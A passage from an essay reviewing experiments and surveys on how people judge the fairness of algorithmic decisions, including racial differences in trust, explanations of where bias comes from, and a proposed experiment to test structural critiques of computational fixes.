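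The numbers better fit the reading that both groups were more suspicious when the victim was a person of colour, whether that was the participant or the friend. White participants' friends were all people of colour, so the first and last rows both describe harm to a person of colour, and the scores for trust and for questioning the outcome are almost the same in those rows. The match is imperfect because 42% of the participants of colour had chosen a friend who was also not white. The fairness question is also ambiguous. Participants rated how fair the outcome was "for you", and a white participant might call an outcome fair for himself because his friend was the one who lost.

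The scenarios do not mention racism. On this reading, participants supply that context themselves and find the same gap in interest rates more suspicious when it follows a familiar pattern of disadvantage. White participants also thought such a system was much less likely to disadvantage them in everyday life than to disadvantage their friend (3.50 against 4.32). If many Americans already bring this background to a scenario, two more paragraphs about discrimination may add little, which is one possible reason for Lima and colleagues' null results.

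### New evidence on explaining where bias comes from

In a newer set of studies, *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, Sarial-Abi and Giannetti (2026) examined whether it matters how an algorithm came to discriminate. They told 366 Black Americans about a hospital chain whose facial recognition system had made mistakes when giving new doctors access to its buildings. Some participants read that the system discriminated against Black people, and others read that it favoured them. The researchers also varied whether participants learned that the cause was training data that did not represent the people the system would be used on.

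Participants who read about discrimination rated their willingness to recommend the hospital chain at 3.24 out of 7 on average when they also read that unrepresentative data was to blame, and at 4.04 when they did not. Without this explanation, participants were no less willing to recommend a hospital whose system discriminated against Black people than one whose system favoured them.

In the first experiment by Lima and colleagues, by contrast, telling participants who were not white that an algorithm had learned from biased decisions did not significantly change how fair they thought it was or how much they trusted it. Differences between the two studies could explain this. Only 127 of those participants were Black, and they rated the algorithm, whereas Sarial-Abi and Giannetti's participants rated the hospital chain that used one. People may blame a company for careless preparation without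 changing their view of algorithms. Lima and colleagues also found that people who had read about injustice placed more blame on the company.

Sarial-Abi and Giannetti also compared other sources of discrimination. People from the affected groups reacted more negatively when an algorithm used a proxy, such as a postcode that stands in for race. They did not do so when it relied on accurate group statistics, such as women taking more leave than men because they do more of the caring. The researchers argue that people see the use of proxies or unrepresentative data as a kind of human stereotyping, but see group statistics as objective.

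This is close to the reverse of the structural critics' priorities. Developers can often repair unrepresentative data by collecting more, and they can at least try to remove a proxy. For Hellman and Green, the harder cases are those where accurate data record the effects of an injustice. If the pattern Sarial-Abi and Giannetti found is general, people object most to the faults that computational fixes can best correct, and least to the predictions that critics think such fixes can't correct.

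### What surveys can add

Surveys measure opinions without trying to change them. In a 2018 Pew survey of 4,594 US adults, cited by Sarial-Abi and Giannetti, 45% of Black respondents and 25% of white respondents considered financial algorithms unfair. For criminal justice algorithms, the figures were 61% and 49%. These results are a poor guide to current opinion because the survey predates ChatGPT and most people's direct experience of AI.

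Black and white Americans differ in income, politics and dealings with banks and courts, and any of these could affect their answers, so we can't conclude from the racial gap that awareness of injustice makes people distrust algorithms. Someone a lender has turned down, for example, may distrust every method of scoring borrowers, whether or not they have thought about structural injustice. To estimate the effect of awareness, researchers have to change it in an experiment or follow the same people as it changes.

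The Pew figures don't necessarily conflict with the hospital studies, where Black participants were the most willing to choose an algorithm after reading about inequality. Pew asked about algorithms without comparing them to human decision-makers, and a person who thinks a credit algorithm is unfair can still think a loan officer would be worse.

Johnson and Zhang (2025), in *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, asked parents how fair they considered different ways of allocating resources in schools. The parents rated algorithms as fairer than traditional methods. Their ratings of school counsellors' fairness did not vary consistently by race or ethnicity. Neither result fits the view that the groups with the most experience of injustice are always the most hostile to algorithms, or always the most hopeful about them.

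Most of this evidence comes from the United States. Of the 39 studies that *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed, 23 were conducted there and almost all were conducted in Western democracies. Bigman and colleagues' experiment in Singapore is a useful exception, although its participants were students at an elite university.

### Longer discussion

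Critics could reasonably say that two paragraphs are unlikely to change a person's view of technology and society. An argument about structural injustice has several steps, and people may need time to ask questions and connect it with their own lives. In the hospital studies, however, texts of a few sentences did shift opinion, though in the opposite direction. A short text may be enough to lower someone's trust in doctors but too short to explain why a fair algorithm could leave an injustice in place.

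The closest evidence comes from discussion groups on child protection tools in Allegheny County. Participants called the tools biased, but they also wanted money for families and more say for the people affected. Green and Kasirzadeh recommend these kinds of reform, and a questionnaire that offers only a choice between a human and an algorithm could not have recorded support for them.

People with long experience of a tool do not always reject it. The county's call screeners still used the tool after years with it, while making allowances for what it missed.

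Neither group can show how discussion affects opinion, because researchers recruited people who already had a stake in child protection, and some may have arrived with firm views. Suppose that 30% of the public opposes such tools, while among people who agree to join a discussion, 60% oppose them before it and 65% after. Comparing participants with the public would suggest that the discussion raised opposition by 35 percentage points, when the actual increase was only 5.

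According to the county, the discussion groups never saw the evidence of smaller racial gaps. If a longer discussion includes mainly one side's evidence, people may become more sceptical because of what they were not told. Group members can also change their opinions because of social pressure rather than a good argument.

A university course on the politics of AI would raise similar problems, because sceptical students are probably more likely to choose it, and students may give the answers they think the lecturer wants to hear. If the course had more applicants than places, the university could get around the first problem by drawing lots for the places. Researchers could then survey both the students who got in and those on the waiting list, before the course and several months after it ended. To reduce the second problem, someone unconnected with the course should run the survey.

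Interviews and discussion groups are still useful for finding out which objections people have. In the review by Starke and colleagues, seven of the 39 studies were purely qualitative, and another ten combined qualitative and quantitative methods. Researchers can use such work to decide what to ask in an experiment, including which alternatives to an algorithm people would like to be offered.

### An experiment on the critics' argument

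Existing experiments mostly vary how much participants know about injustice. The critics' case needs a further step, from the existence of injustice to the inadequacy of a computational fix. An experiment could separate the two by giving randomly assigned groups different texts of equal length about hiring:

| Text | Content |
|---|---|
| Neutral | How companies recruit, with nothing about injustice |
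| Prejudice | Recruiters have rejected Black applicants in favour of equally qualified white ones |
| Structure | Unequal housing and school funding leave Black applicants with fewer qualifications, even where recruiters treat everyone alike |
| Structure and critique | The same facts, and the argument that an accurate algorithm would pass this disadvantage on and leave schools and housing as they are |
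| Structure and defence | The same facts, and the argument that a well-designed algorithm is easier to inspect than a recruiter and could help direct support to disadvantaged applicants |

Comparing the prejudice text with the neutral one would roughly repeat what Lima and colleagues did. Comparing the structure text with the neutral one would measure the effect of structural information. Only comparing the critique with the structure text would isolate the effect of the critics' argument, because both groups would have the same facts. The text with the defence would show whether people respond to the content of an argument or become more critical after reading any long discussion of algorithms. Critics and defenders should each approve the text presenting their side, so that neither can later dismiss the result by saying their view was misrepresented.

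All participants would then read about the same algorithm. The company should present it as a solution to unequal hiring, and it should pass a stated fairness test. Its ratings would have room to fall, unlike those of the openly biased algorithm in the first experiment. If they did fall, participants could no longer be objecting merely to a faulty tool that a better one could replace.

Participants should rate the algorithm and human recruiters separately, in random order, so that researchers can tell which rating has changed. They should also divide an imaginary budget between improving the algorithm, training recruiters and funding poorer schools. Someone might still rate the algorithm as fair but move money from it to the schools. Kasirzadeh could count that as agreement with her, since she wants both fair algorithms and wider reform.

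Green's approach suggests a more selective reaction. Researchers could test for it by also asking each participant to judge a tool that scores defendants for bail and one that clears old criminal records, and they should report the two results separately.

Such an experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% level, researchers need about

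$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people in each group. For a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, about 0.3 points on the scales of the first experiment, that is roughly 390 people per text and 2,000 in all. Detecting a difference of the same size between the reactions of Black and white participants would take four times as many, about 1,570 per text, with equal numbers from each group. Researchers with less money could drop the prejudice text, which earlier studies have already covered.

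The researchers should publish their plan in advance, including how small an effect they would treat as negligible. They should also check whether participants understood the text but keep everyone in the main analysis, to avoid the problem with exclusions in the hospital studies. A second survey a month later would show whether any change had lasted. If the texts had no effect, the researchers could randomly invite new participants to discuss either the critique or an unrelated topic for two hours, to find out whether people need more time with the argument than a page of reading allows.
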